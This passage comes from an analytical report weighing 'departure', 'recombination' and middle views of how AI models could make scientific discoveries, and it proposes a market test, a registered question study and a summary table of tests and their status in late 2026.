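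Mao has also registered 200 questions from four methods, to be scored against papers published between 2027 and 2030. The study will record questions that fail as well as those that succeed, and no model could have had access to the answers when it proposed the questions. But because the study starts from questions, it will not trace where discoveries came from.

### Looking for a lasting market lead

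A market test would require data on how strongly each developer anchors its models, when that changed, and how long rivals took to match the results. The best comparison would be between successive models from the same company, with similar computing budgets. The departure view predicts that loosening the anchor brings a lead that anchored rivals can't close by spending more on their usual methods, while the recombination view predicts that they can. The middle view predicts a lasting lead for companies that look for unusual combinations, even if they keep a fairly strong anchor.

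Each view would lose support if the opposite of what it predicts happened repeatedly in fields with different kinds of evaluator. One company's success would prove little. If five of ten developers loosened their anchors, the top three would all be among those five by chance about 8% of the time. Companies that loosen their anchors may also have better staff or more computing power. A rival that copies their outputs may catch up, but this would not show that an anchored search could have made the discovery.

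DeepSeek's published experiments and the investment in Ineffable Intelligence are relevant to this test, but neither shows a lasting lead. The leading developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to compare them. An auditor could collect the figures in confidence and publish only the comparison, which would probably be easier than persuading rivals to reveal their methods.

| Test | Departure view predicts | Recombination view predicts | Middle view predicts | Status in late 2026 |
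|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later discoveries from models with early cutoffs | Failure unless the model moves far from human text | Success with a plain prompt | Success mostly with assigned combinations | Models exist, but are weak and have leaks |
| Probability of the key step | Unaffordable even after the model has the right connection | Affordable to sample | Unlikely connection, but a likely argument once the model has it | Measured for events, hardly at all for major ideas |
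| Equal budgets and evaluators, different priors | Broad search wins as checks increase | Anchored search wins at affordable budgets | Best results at a moderate distance | Partial comparisons only |
| Blind tracing with registered failures | Important steps without precedent | Clear precedents for nearly every step | Precedents in fields that seldom meet | No full test; Mao's questions await scoring |
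| Market results | A lead that anchored rivals can't close | Anchored rivals catch up | A lead from unusual combinations | Too little public data |
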